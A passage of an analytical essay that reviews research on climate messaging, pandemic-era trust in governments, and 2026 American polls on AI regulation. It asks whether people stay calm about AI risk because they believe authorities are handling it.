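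Even where the message worked, system justification may not be the reason. The researchers who proposed the message say it also draws on theories of social identity, so a rise in belief could come from love of country without any wish to defend the country's institutions. Most of the effect may also have come from the local examples. Another message, which also used recent disasters in the participant's own region but made no appeal to patriotism, had the largest effect on belief of all eleven. A third was patriotic but had no local examples. It called clean energy the American (or French, or Kenyan) solution to the climate crisis and showed someone holding the national flag. It raised belief only among liberals and had no reliable effect on anyone's support for policies. This comparison is rough, because the messages also differed in length and in what people had to do, but it suggests that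 the local disasters influenced people more than the patriotism did.

The tree-planting results partly reflect how long the messages took to read. People had set aside about 15 minutes for the survey, and the messages that reduced planting most were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and her colleagues adjusted for the time each person had spent on the message, the system-justification message and four others appeared to increase planting. They present this analysis as exploratory, and it needs caution because it in effect compares people who hurried through a long message with people who read the control passage from Dickens slowly, and these may be different sorts of people.

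Another of the eleven messages is a large test of something close to Feinberg and Willer's claim. It told people that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". If dire warnings cause denial, this one should have lowered belief in climate change. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues report no fall in belief among liberals or conservatives, and no reliable rise. The message did lower conservatives' support for climate policies, and both groups planted fewer trees. Vlasceanu and her colleagues suggest that the gloom may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, although this was also one of the longer messages.

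The megastudy did not measure just-world beliefs, so it can't rule out that belief in climate change fell among people who hold them strongly. But if dire warnings commonly produced denial, we would expect some sign of it among tens of thousands of people. The gloomy message reduced tree planting but increased sharing, which suggests that people accepted that the problem was serious and wanted others to hear about it.

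Psychologists had not expected much of this. In a related study, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict how American participants would react. The academics did better on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted tree planting accurately. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another tournament of this kind, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not motivate them to act, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote the method. Predictions about how people will react to warnings about AI, including those in the first section, deserve similar doubt until somebody tests them.

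### Accepting the danger but trusting someone to solve it

How likely a catastrophe seems to people depends on how likely they think it would be if nobody acted, and on how likely they think it is that somebody will act in time. A person who thinks climate change is a hoax may therefore be as calm as one who thinks engineers will fix it.

| Person | Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | Chance that someone prevents it | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
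|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| In denial | 12.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Reassured | 50% | 80% | 10% |

If a pollster asks only how likely a catastrophe is, the person in denial and the reassured person both answer 10%. But they would react differently to news. Suppose a scientific report convinces everyone that the chance of catastrophe without action is 50%. The person in denial would raise their overall estimate to 40%, the same as the worried person's. The reassured person already accepted the 50% figure, so their estimate would stay at 10%. To worry this person, the news would have to be about the people who are supposed to prevent the catastrophe, for instance that they had missed their targets.

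The belief that authorities will manage AI risk is of this kind. Someone who says that the "adults in the room" are dealing with AI may agree with everything a worried scientist says about what the systems could do. Facts about the danger would not change their mind, and might even strengthen the belief, since they may assume that the authorities have read the same facts. Denying AI risk may also be comforting, but it is a separate belief that requires a different response.

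Many climate studies can't distinguish denial of the danger from reassurance that it will be handled. A widely used questionnaire on environmental attitudes, the New Ecological Paradigm, includes a statement that human ingenuity will keep us from making the earth unlivable. Agreement counts as a less environmentalist answer, yet a person can agree and also accept every finding of climate science. The megastudy's measure of belief would detect denial but not reassurance, because people who thought their government had climate change under control could have agreed completely with all four of its statements about the danger. Vlasceanu and her colleagues did ask how much people trusted their government and how competent they thought climate scientists were, but only in the comparison group, so the answers can't show whether any of the messages changed people's trust.

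Feinberg and Willer's first experiment came closer to measuring reassurance. Resilience reports that students who read the article with the hopeful ending became more willing to accept global warming and also had more faith in the ability of science to solve it. Their greater faith need not have come from a desire for comfort, since only they had just read about promising technologies. Still, the result suggests that offering solutions to overcome denial may make people more complacent about whether anyone will carry them out.

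*Faith in science.* In 2014 Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens reported a series of experiments in which some people read that science was making rapid progress, while others read texts that questioned this. Those who had read about rapid progress were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Meijers and Rutjens explain this with compensatory control theory. If science is advancing steadily, the world seems orderly, and people feel less need to restore order through their own behaviour.

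This is one of the closest parallels to the reassuring belief about AI. Confidence in scientists' work was enough to make participants do less, even though nobody told them that climate change was unreal. The experiments changed people's faith in science and measured what they did, so they show what reassurance may lead to, but not that people adopt it because they feel helpless. The effect could also be reasonable, because one household's recycling matters less if researchers are about to solve the problem. With AI, scientific progress is also the source of the danger, which complicates the parallel. A person who believes that AI research is advancing quickly could conclude either that the safety problems will be solved or that the systems will become dangerous sooner.

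To show that people are confident partly because confidence is comforting, researchers need evidence that fear itself makes people more confident that somebody can solve the problem. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues looked for this in 2015 and found that people who felt more threatened by climate change tended to believe more strongly in collective efficacy, the ability of people acting together to deal with it. This is odd if people simply judge the evidence, since a larger problem should seem harder to solve. Hornsey and his colleagues suggest that people who feel threatened want to believe that the outcome can still be controlled.

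The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a climate campaigner is likely to be both more alarmed than most people and more hopeful about what campaigns can achieve. Collective efficacy, the belief that "we can solve this together", also gives people a reason to join in, whereas the reassuring belief that "they are solving it" gives them a reason to stay at home. If fear of AI works as fear of climate change did in these studies, it could lead people to protest as easily as it could make them complacent.

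The megastudy supports the view that confidence in collective action need not make people complacent. One of its messages described problems that people had already solved together, such as the damage to the ozone layer, and protests that had led to new climate policies. The message raised both belief in climate change and support for climate policies, among conservatives as well as liberals, even though it could have suggested that somebody else would solve the problem. The wording probably mattered, because the message described success as depending on people coming together to "demand systemic change". However, it led conservatives to plant fewer trees, though this may again be because it took time to read.

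Another message said that more and more people around the world were taking action on climate change. It did not reliably reduce tree planting among either liberals or conservatives. A reduction would be expected if people leave a problem to others whenever they hear that others are working on it, like the students who heard a seizure over the intercom.

News of progress may be more reassuring when it leaves people with nothing to do. In 2016 Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave people an optimistic message about progress in reducing carbon emissions. It made climate change seem less risky and less distressing, and people who were less distressed were also less motivated to help reduce emissions. The message about the ozone layer had presented success as the result of public pressure, which readers could add to, but this one described progress already made, which readers could take as a sign that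 the problem was being handled. An announcement that AI companies have agreed on new safety rules would resemble the emissions message, because it would give the public nothing to do.

### Carbon removal and geoengineering

Climate policy researchers use the term "moral hazard" for the worry that people who hear about a technical solution may become complacent and stop supporting cuts in emissions. The term comes from insurance, where people with cover may take less care. The technical solutions are carbon dioxide removal, which takes the gas out of the air, and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

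In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues tested this on 984 American adults, some of whom read about carbon removal. Those who read about it in general terms, or about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less threatening, and people who saw less threat were less supportive of policies to cut emissions. The pattern was clearer among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect, and it increased conservatives' support for the policies.

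The researchers estimated an indirect reduction in support, through lower perceived threat. In some cases the information also raised support directly, which partly offset the reduction, so the study doesn't show that hearing about carbon removal always lowers support overall. Like the last link in Shepherd and Kay's work on jargon, the link between lower threat and weaker support is only a correlation.

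A 2016 study of more than 650 people in Germany, by Christine Merk and colleagues, found the opposite of moral hazard. The researchers told some participants about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let all of them pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the plan offset more than those who had not. The data suggested that they saw the technology as a threat in its own right. People may also infer that the problem is worse than they had thought if scientists are seriously considering something so drastic.

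People's reaction to a technology seems to depend on how it is described. In a 2019 American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, describing geoengineering as a major solution made people worry less about climate change, and less worry went with weaker support for cutting emissions. Spraying particles into the sky sounds alarming, while using machines to remove carbon dioxide sounds like a service somebody else provides. This may be why the German and American results differ, although the studies also used different measures, and spending one's own money is a stricter test than approving of a policy.

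None of these experiments shows that people trust a solution because they need comfort. The information itself is a reason to worry a little less after learning that carbon removal is possible, or to worry more after learning that scientists are considering spraying the atmosphere. To test whether a need for comfort plays a role, the researchers would have had to make some people feel more helpless about the climate and then see whether they rated the same technology as more likely to work.

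The experiments show that news of a solution can either calm or alarm people, and news about how AI is being managed may do the same. When a government sets up an institute to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, some people will conclude that experts are handling the risk. Others may learn for the first time that the systems could have such abilities, and start to worry.

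## The COVID-19 pandemic: what happened to trust and caution in a real emergency

In early 2020, people in most countries faced a danger they couldn't see, knew little about and couldn't stop by themselves. Compensatory control theory predicts that people in this position will put more faith in their governments. Researchers could test this prediction because pollsters were already asking about approval and trust. Governments also had to act within weeks, so the public soon had evidence of how well their governments were doing.

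### The rally of early 2020

Political scientists first studied the rally effect, a rise in support for leaders or institutions at the onset of a crisis, in the approval ratings of American presidents during international conflicts. Yam, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *The rise of COVID-19 cases is associated with support for world leaders*, looked for this effect in the first 120 days of 2020. They compared 1,411,200 ratings of 11 leaders, including those of Brazil, India, Germany and the United States, with the number of confirmed cases each day. Approval rose as cases did. UNC-Chapel Hill (2020) reported an average gain of 14 points in an interview with Joshua Jackson, one of the researchers. US state governors gained 15 to 20 points, and President Donald Trump gained less.

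Jackson says that people rallied around their leaders regardless of how well those leaders handled the pandemic. Neither the amount of testing nor success in slowing the spread affected support for governors. This looks like trust without evidence of competence, which a need for comfort would explain. But ignorance could also explain it, because few voters in March and April 2020 could have known which governors were doing well.

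The main result also has a statistical problem. Cases and approval both rose almost everywhere in those months, and any two things that rise over the same weeks will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Pepinsky (2020), in *COVID-19 Cases Counts, Political Support, and Cointegration*, reanalysed the Hong Kong ratings by averaging them by day and using a model of day-to-day changes, in which a shared upward trend can't produce a correlation. He found no positive link between cases and support for the chief executive. He used the simplest model he knew and did not reanalyse the other countries, so his result is a reason for caution about the main finding but does not refute it.

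Schraff (2020), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, used a representative Dutch household survey from March 2020 to examine whether the lockdown or the spread of the virus was raising trust. Trust was higher after the lockdown began, but it had already been rising, and the lockdown's apparent effect disappeared once he allowed for this trend. The number of infections still predicted trust. People's views of the economy and their trust in other people, which usually help to predict political trust, mattered less as the virus spread. He concludes that fear pushed people's usual judgments aside and made them cling to institutions as a "lifebuoy". They may also have been judging the government on health instead of the economy, which would be sensible in a pandemic.

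Hegewald and Schraff (2022), in *Who rallies around the flag?*, compared 1,832 Dutch people's trust in parliament in March 2020, rated from 0 to 10, with ratings from the previous December and January. As cases rose, trust increased sharply among people aged 55 and over but not among those aged 30 and under. It also increased more among people with low incomes and among those least satisfied with the economy. People who had trusted parliament least before the pandemic gained about one point, while those who started above 6.25 gained nothing.

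Some of that one-point gain may be a statistical artefact. People who give a very low answer often do so partly by chance, and tend to give a more typical one next time. Suppose the average is 6 and the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys is 0.8, with the same spread of answers each time. Someone who answered 1 in December would then be expected to answer 2 in March even if the pandemic had changed nobody's mind. Hegewald and Schraff have better evidence from people who had voted for populist parties, because they did not select this group by its earlier trust scores. Trust rose faster among these people than among other voters, although the difference just missed statistical significance in a stricter analysis.

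### Comfort, or something else?

A need for comfort would explain why trust in institutions rose as the virus came closer. It also fits the age difference in trust, because older people had far more to fear. But older people also gained more from lockdowns, while young people suffered more of the social harm, so the two groups had good reason to view the institutions responsible differently.

Trust in government may have risen simply because people approved of what governments did. PsyPost's *New study reports increased trust in government and support for democracy* (2020) describes a survey by Damien Bol and colleagues of about 1,000 people in each of 15 Western European countries. Seven of the countries introduced a lockdown during the survey, so the researchers could compare people who answered before it with people who answered after. According to *Political attitude change over time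 following COVID-19 lockdown*, Bol's team found more trust in government, satisfaction with democracy and support for the governing party after lockdown, and thought people had judged the lockdowns good and necessary.

Schraff's Dutch results count against this explanation, and so does a study by Catherine De Vries and colleagues, which Hegewald and Schraff cite. It found that support for governments had already risen when other countries imposed the first lockdowns. But people may have been approving of measures other than lockdowns, since by early March many governments were holding daily briefings, tracing contacts and cancelling events.

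A second possible explanation is that people heard little criticism of the government. At the start of a crisis, the government has most of the information, journalists report what it tells them, and opposition politicians keep quiet or offer support. Voters may find this reassuring, even if the critics only want to avoid looking disloyal. This explanation doesn't assume that people trust the government because they want comfort, and it predicts that trust will fall once politicians start arguing again.

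In Italy, trust in parliament, the courts and the police rose between mid-2019 and April 2020, but trust in the European Union and the United Nations did not. If people had only wanted to believe that somebody powerful was in control, they might have trusted international bodies more as well. The researchers who found this suggest patriotism as an explanation, because the crisis made people think of themselves as Italians first. Many Italians also felt that Europe had been slow to help them, which is a good reason not to trust it more.

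Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by measuring fear. *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag* (2023) followed a Dutch panel from just before the first lockdown until October 2020, and identifies fear of infection as one cause of the rise in trust. Hegewald and Schraff cite similar findings from Switzerland, where fear was associated with more trust and anger with less. But Lehrer's *Rallying around the leader in times of crises*, which used German panel data, reports that judging the virus to be a threat raised approval of the leader, while feeling anxious lowered it.

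Lehrer's result is hard to reconcile with the comfort explanation, because anxious people should want reassurance most. Someone who calmly judges the virus to be dangerous may support a leader simply because a dangerous virus calls for a strong response. However, anxiety and trust could affect each other. People who think the government is failing have more to be anxious about, and people who trust it may stop feeling anxious. The people still anxious when surveyed would then be those whom trust had not comforted.

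Two experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people to remind of the pandemic before they rated politicians. *The early COVID-19 pandemic and democratic attitudes* reports that in Haiti, early in the pandemic, people who were reminded of it gave President Jovenel Moïse an average of 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.00 among the others. Almost nobody in either group wanted to vote for him. *When Distrust Goes Viral* reports the opposite effect in a large European experiment in June 2020, where people who answered questions about COVID-19 first had less trust in politicians, the media and the European Union.

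Differences in the questions and countries may explain some of the disagreement. But by June, thinking about the pandemic also meant thinking about how governments had handled it. If danger automatically made people trust those in charge, trust should have risen at least slightly in the European experiment.

### How long it lasted

Jackson's team could not say how long the rally would last, because their data ended in April 2020. In the Netherlands, van der Heijden and Oberman found in *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* that the share of the population that trusted the government fell from 69% at the start of the pandemic to 29% a year and a half later. Rally effects usually fade, and the one during the Gulf War lasted about ten months.

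In England after the first wave, people trusted the government less when the danger was greater. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* reports that trust was lowest around New Year 2021, when cases were highest. Only 27.7% of people then had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the government to control the virus, compared with 44.0% in late March, when cases were lowest and restrictions were easing. The question was about the government's ability, and the answers are roughly what we would expect if people were judging by results.

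The English may still have wanted reassurance in January 2021, since they had as much to fear then as in the previous spring, but if so, that desire was too weak to outweigh what they had seen. Voters don't always judge by results, though. *Political Consequences of COVID-19 and Media Framing in South Korea* contrasts Japan, where the prime minister lost some support early on as doubts about his government's ability grew, with Italy, where support rose despite very high death rates.

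During the pandemic, everyone could read the daily number of deaths and compare it with the number in other countries. There is no similar count of how close an AI system has come to causing a catastrophe, so unjustified trust in the people managing AI might last longer than trust in the Dutch government did.

### Did trust make people careless?

Wong and Jensen (2020), in *The paradox of trust*, argued that people in Singapore trusted their government so much to contain the virus that they saw little risk to themselves and were slower to take precautions. Surveys of floods and other hazards would lead us to expect this pattern.

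Other evidence from Singapore in the same months points the other way. *Government trust, perceptions of COVID-19 and behaviour change* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2020) surveyed Singaporeans every two weeks from January 2020. Those who trusted the government's communications were more likely to protect themselves, according to a summary in *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021).

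Han and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of the question, using the PsyCorona survey of 23,733 people in 23 countries in April and May 2020. They measured trust by asking whether people trusted the government to take the right measures and whether they thought their country could fight the virus and its economic consequences. They measured precautions by asking about washing hands, avoiding crowds and self-quarantine. Because researchers can combine these answers in many ways, Han's team ran 75 versions of the analysis. In every version, people with more trust reported taking more precautions. In the median version, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on precautions.

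This association is small, equivalent to about 3% of the variation in precautions. People also reported their own behaviour, and those who trust the government may be more embarrassed to admit ignoring its advice. When Han and colleagues compared countries instead of individuals, they found no clear relationship between average trust and average precautions. But they also followed 7,785 people for up to several months, and those who initially trusted the government more were slower to give up their precautions. So trust doesn't seem to have made them complacent later either.

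*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) analysed estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, so its results don't depend on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Countries with more trust in government had lower infection rates. If trust itself reduced infections, raising every country to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have prevented about 40%. The gap suggests that trust between people mattered more than trust in government, although countries such as Denmark differ from others in many ways that a statistical model may miss.

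People can feel safer because they trust the government and still be more careful than people who trust it less. They may stay at home because someone they trust asks them to, even if they are less afraid. An early review of the research, *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, cites one cross-national study in which people who trusted the government saw less risk, and others that linked trust to more compliance and fewer deaths.

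This also helps with a result that looks like support for Wong and Jensen. *Risk-driven or authority-based?* reports that among people in China who trusted the government and medical experts, compliance depended less on how risky they thought the virus was. The article presents this as a paradox in which trust weakens compliance. The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions*, on surveys in Austria, Britain and Germany between April 2020 and February 2021, reports that trust was strongly associated with compliance only among people with little fear. These are two descriptions of the same kind of pattern, as some invented percentages show:

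| Share of people who follow the rules (invented) | Little fear | Much fear |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 30% | 80% |
| High trust | 70% | 85% |

Fear raises compliance by 50 points among people with low trust but by only 15 among people with high trust, so trust weakens the link between fear and compliance. But people with high trust comply more whether their fear is low or high. To show that trust makes people careless, researchers would have to find that trusting people comply less, not just that their compliance depends less on fear.

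### What authorities ask people to do

The effect of trust on caution probably depends on what the authorities recommend. Suppose each standard deviation of trust lowered the perceived risk of the virus by 0.16 standard deviations, the figure from the survey of 33 hazards. Suppose also that each standard deviation of perceived risk made people 0.3 standard deviations more cautious (this figure and the 0.2 below are invented). Trust would then make people about 0.05 standard deviations less cautious, because they would feel safer. If the authorities were also asking everyone to stay at home, and trust made people 0.2 standard deviations more cautious because they were more willing to comply, the net effect would be an increase in caution of about 0.15. If the authorities asked for nothing, only the drop of 0.05 would remain.

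Most of the evidence that trust made people more careful comes from periods when governments were asking people to take strict precautions. When Han and colleagues began their survey in April 2020, much of the world was under lockdown. In Singapore, by contrast, the government advised people until early April to wear a mask only if they felt ill. A healthy person who trusted the government and followed this advice would have gone out without a mask, and a researcher might count that person as careless.

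In March 2020 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, publicly dismissed the risks of the virus and criticised efforts to isolate people. In *More Than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata used mobile phone location data and found that social distancing then fell in places where he had strong support, compared with places where he had less. His supporters may have disliked restrictions already, but the timing suggests that his words made a difference. They trusted a politician, but not necessarily the health authorities, who were giving different advice.

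No government has yet asked the general public to take precautions against catastrophic AI risks like washing their hands or staying at home during the pandemic. If the explanation above is right, trust in AI authorities would therefore do little to make people more careful and would mainly make them feel safer.

### Perceived control and fairness

The theories in the first section are about particular psychological needs, but most studies of the rally measured only trust or approval. Roccato, Colloca and colleagues set out to test compensatory control in *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust* (2021). They surveyed 1,070 Italian adults three times, asking about trust in May and June 2019, about trust and control over one's life in April 2020 during the strict lockdown, and about anxiety and anger in October 2020.

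People whose trust in political institutions had risen more since 2019 felt more in control of their lives in April 2020, and people who felt more in control were less anxious and angry in October. Roccato and colleagues conclude that trusting institutions helped people cope, but the effect they estimate is tiny. A one standard deviation larger rise in trust went with 0.14 standard deviations more control, and each standard deviation of control went with 0.14 standard deviations less anxiety. Through feeling in control, then, the larger rise in trust predicted about 0.02 standard deviations less anxiety.

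The study also tests only half of the theory. Roccato's team did not ask about control before the pandemic, so they can't tell whether the Italians who lost the most control gained the most trust. They also did not measure anxiety in 2019, so people who were already calm may have felt in control in April, thought well of parliament and stayed calm until October. The result is still useful because the theory depends on trust comforting people, and the study found at least a faint sign that it did.

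Han and colleagues came closer to measuring system justification when they asked people whether they were treated fairly compared with others in society. Those who said yes had more trust in the government's handling of the virus (a standardised coefficient of 0.25). Seeing the government as well organised predicted trust more strongly (0.36), and receiving clear messages about what to do predicted it almost as strongly as fairness did (0.23). People therefore seem to have based their trust on signs of competence as well as on a general belief that society is fair. But people who already like the government will tend to call it organised, clear and fair, and one survey can't show which opinion came first.

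People who felt they knew more about COVID-19 also trusted the government very slightly more (0.06), the reverse of what Shepherd and Kay would expect. But governments were the main source of information about the virus in the spring of 2020, so the people who felt well informed may have been those who listened to official briefings. The comparison is therefore not a clean test of the theory. None of these questions measures belief in a just world.

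### The countries that were supposed to be ready

People who trusted their governments to handle an epidemic could cite expert opinion, whether or not they held that trust because it was comforting. In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second with 77.9. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking as evidence that the United States was ready.

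The index's own report was much less reassuring than the ranking. It concluded that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was 40.2. The United States also scored poorly on access to health care. A reader who saw only the ranking would have learned that America was better prepared than other countries, but it could still have been badly prepared.

The World Health Organization later estimated that the index's two top-ranked countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, had about 140 and 109 more deaths a year per 100,000 people than normal in 2020 and 2021. The world average was roughly 95. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than normal. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores did not report fewer deaths, and some found that they reported more.

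But reported deaths are a poor way to check the index. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to the virus, and one records 95% of these deaths while the other records 20%. The official figures will be 950 and 200 per million, so the country with better laboratories and record-keeping will look almost five times worse. The index gives high scores for these same strengths. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and to have many old people, who were much more likely to die if infected.

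Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by using excess deaths, which include those that nobody attributed to the virus, and by adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had generally done better, although the United States, which ranked first, remained an exception. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, so they had an interest in the result, but their corrections are reasonable. Bollyky's team also adjusted for age and for unreported infections, and found no meaningful link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. The two teams measured different outcomes and made different adjustments, and it is still unclear whether the index predicted anything useful.

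The early failure of American testing shows how the ranking could mislead. The index had ranked the United States first for detecting epidemics early, with 98.2 points. In early February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent test kits to state laboratories. Many soon found that the kits gave positive results for samples that contained no virus. The agency's scientists later traced the fault to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. Federal emergency rules made it difficult for other laboratories to use their own tests until the end of the month. By then the virus had been spreading for weeks in places where hardly anyone could get a test.

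The CDC knew of the danger, was trying to deal with it, and had some of the best laboratories in the world. Of the three assumptions behind the reassuring belief, only the assumption that the authorities were *able* to manage the danger failed. Outsiders had good reason to think the agency could do the task it failed at. A person who relied on the index in January 2020 was reasonably relying on experts, and not necessarily out of a wish for comfort.

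Some officials had better information. During 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies, states and hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report from October 2019, the same month the index appeared, described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of equipment that the country could not quickly make. The department did not publish the draft, and most Americans could not read about it until *The New York Times* reported on it in March 2020.

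## Opinion surveys on AI: do people think someone is handling it?

A comforting motive can explain public calm about AI only if many people believe that the authorities are managing it, and in recent polls most Americans don't. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 members of a panel that represents the US adult population. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 67% had not too much or no confidence in their government "to regulate use of AI effectively". The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop the technology responsibly.

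The two figures don't show that people think companies are more competent than the government, because "effectively" refers mostly to ability and "responsibly" mostly to intentions. Still, both questions are about a specific task, which makes them more useful here than a general question about trusting Washington to do what is right.

At most a third of Americans had more than a little confidence in the government on AI. That is still tens of millions of people, and some of them may well hold the reassuring belief. Who they are seems to depend on who is president. Pew Research Center had asked the same question in 2024, when Joe Biden was in office:

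| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |

Democrats lost confidence in the government when Trump took over, and Republicans gained some. Neither group had become much more or less able to understand AI or protect itself from it, so a change in helplessness can't easily explain the shift. People were probably judging the new administration's policies or just siding with their party. Researchers would therefore have to rule out party loyalty, as well as attachment to one's country, as rival explanations. Most Republicans still had little confidence in the government, even though their own party was running it.

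Polls from the autumn of 2026 gave similar results. In one by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). People who think somebody is managing AI well would presumably choose "about right", but so would people who see no danger in it. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

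CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Respondents tend not to think the companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves, and want the government to share the job. Few want to stop AI altogether, partly because people think the country has to compete with China.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) also reports that a majority supports more regulation, and that people in both parties distrust big technology companies.

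People who want more AI regulation may still be badly wrong about how much there is now. A person could assume that a federal agency inspects every new AI system before its release and still want the agency to be stricter. Pollsters could ask people what they think the law already requires. Without such a question, it's hard to know how many people are reassured by safeguards that don't exist.

Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. People can want such experts to do this work without believing that any are doing it.

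People may be motivated to trust authorities for comfort even if their average trust is low. Feeling helpless about AI might make them less distrustful without making them confident, as reading the difficult text did in Shepherd and Kay's recession experiment. But if that's all it does, the motive wouldn't explain why people fail to act on their worries.

### Resignation

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job, and he mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Compensatory control theory is about people who feel they lack control, as he did, yet in the remarks that the Los Angeles Times printed he didn't suggest that the government or anyone else would handle the problem. He expected AI to keep evolving and didn't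 know where it would end.

The interview illustrates another explanation for inaction, though one interview proves nothing about the public. Resigned people believe that nothing they do will affect the outcome, so they may be as passive as someone who thinks the experts have solved everything, even if they are as frightened as a campaigner. Another person in the same article, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, said that AI progresses by itself once it gets going, so its speed didn't bother her. Her response is closer to what Jost expects, which is that people come to accept a change they regard as inevitable.

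Pollsters could help separate these attitudes by asking how likely it is that somebody will prevent a catastrophe and whether people like the respondent can make any difference. Reassured people would say that prevention is likely. Resigned people would say that it is unlikely and that people like them can't make a difference. Someone who thought prevention was unlikely but believed that people like them could make a difference would have a reason to join a protest.

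Resignation fits the polls better than reassurance does, since people report a lot of worry and little trust. But the polls mostly measure opinions, so they don't show how many worried people are inactive, and some of those who are may have more urgent concerns. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though a lower one than inflation and the economy. Telling a pollster that AI needs more regulation takes little effort, and a person can sincerely say so but still choose a candidate based on food prices.

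### What trust does to support for regulation

People who trust the authorities might ask less of them. In the surveys on the pandemic, climate change and farmed animals, trust was associated with weaker support for policies among people who lacked control. On AI, the link between trust and policy support depends a good deal on whom people trust.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed answers from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their trust in governments, as one of the "parts" of AI systems, at 3.09 and their trust in companies at 3.42. Yet they tended to agree that governments have "the power to effectively enforce regulations on the development of AI", with an average of 4.79. Many Americans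 apparently thought governments could control AI but didn't trust them with it.

Bullock and colleagues also asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. Their table gives an average of 4.84, but this must be a misprint, because it doesn't fit the combined average of 3.34 they report for their three questions about companies. Working backwards from 3.34 gives about 3.4, which means that more people said no than yes. The average for whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits was 3.19, so more people said no than yes to that too.

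People who trusted governments more saw AI as less dangerous (a correlation of −0.31), as in the surveys of other hazards. But believing that governments have the power to regulate AI seems to have been almost unrelated to perceived danger. The published correlations imply a figure close to zero for the two questions about this power combined. This makes sense if people think governments may not use it.

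The survey also asked about one set of policies to slow AI development through regulation and public campaigns, and another to ban AI that is smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The table shows how many standard deviations support for these policies changes when one kind of trust rises by one standard deviation, holding the other kinds of trust and people's background constant. The last two columns also hold perceived risk constant.

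| Trust in | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, same perceived risk | Bans, same perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Trust in the government went with more support for regulation, and trust in the companies mostly went with less. Both patterns can be explained without assuming that people want comfort, since someone who thinks the companies will be careful sees less need for a law, and someone who thinks the government is competent has more reason to want it to intervene.

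The positive figures for governments in the table come from comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in the technology. They show how support for slowing AI differs when someone trusts the government more than we would expect from their other answers. Without this adjustment, people who trusted governments more were *less* keen to slow AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because people who trust governments usually trust companies and the technology as well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.62). Someone who was one standard deviation more trusting of all three would be 0.41 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI (0.23 − 0.27 − 0.37). A person who vaguely believes that there are "adults in the room" is probably closer to this generally trusting person than to someone who relies on regulators to restrain companies.

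The measure of trust in governments also combined the trust question with the two about power. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, its coefficients fell to 0.09 for both policies. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from people who think governments can enforce rules and so see more point in having them.

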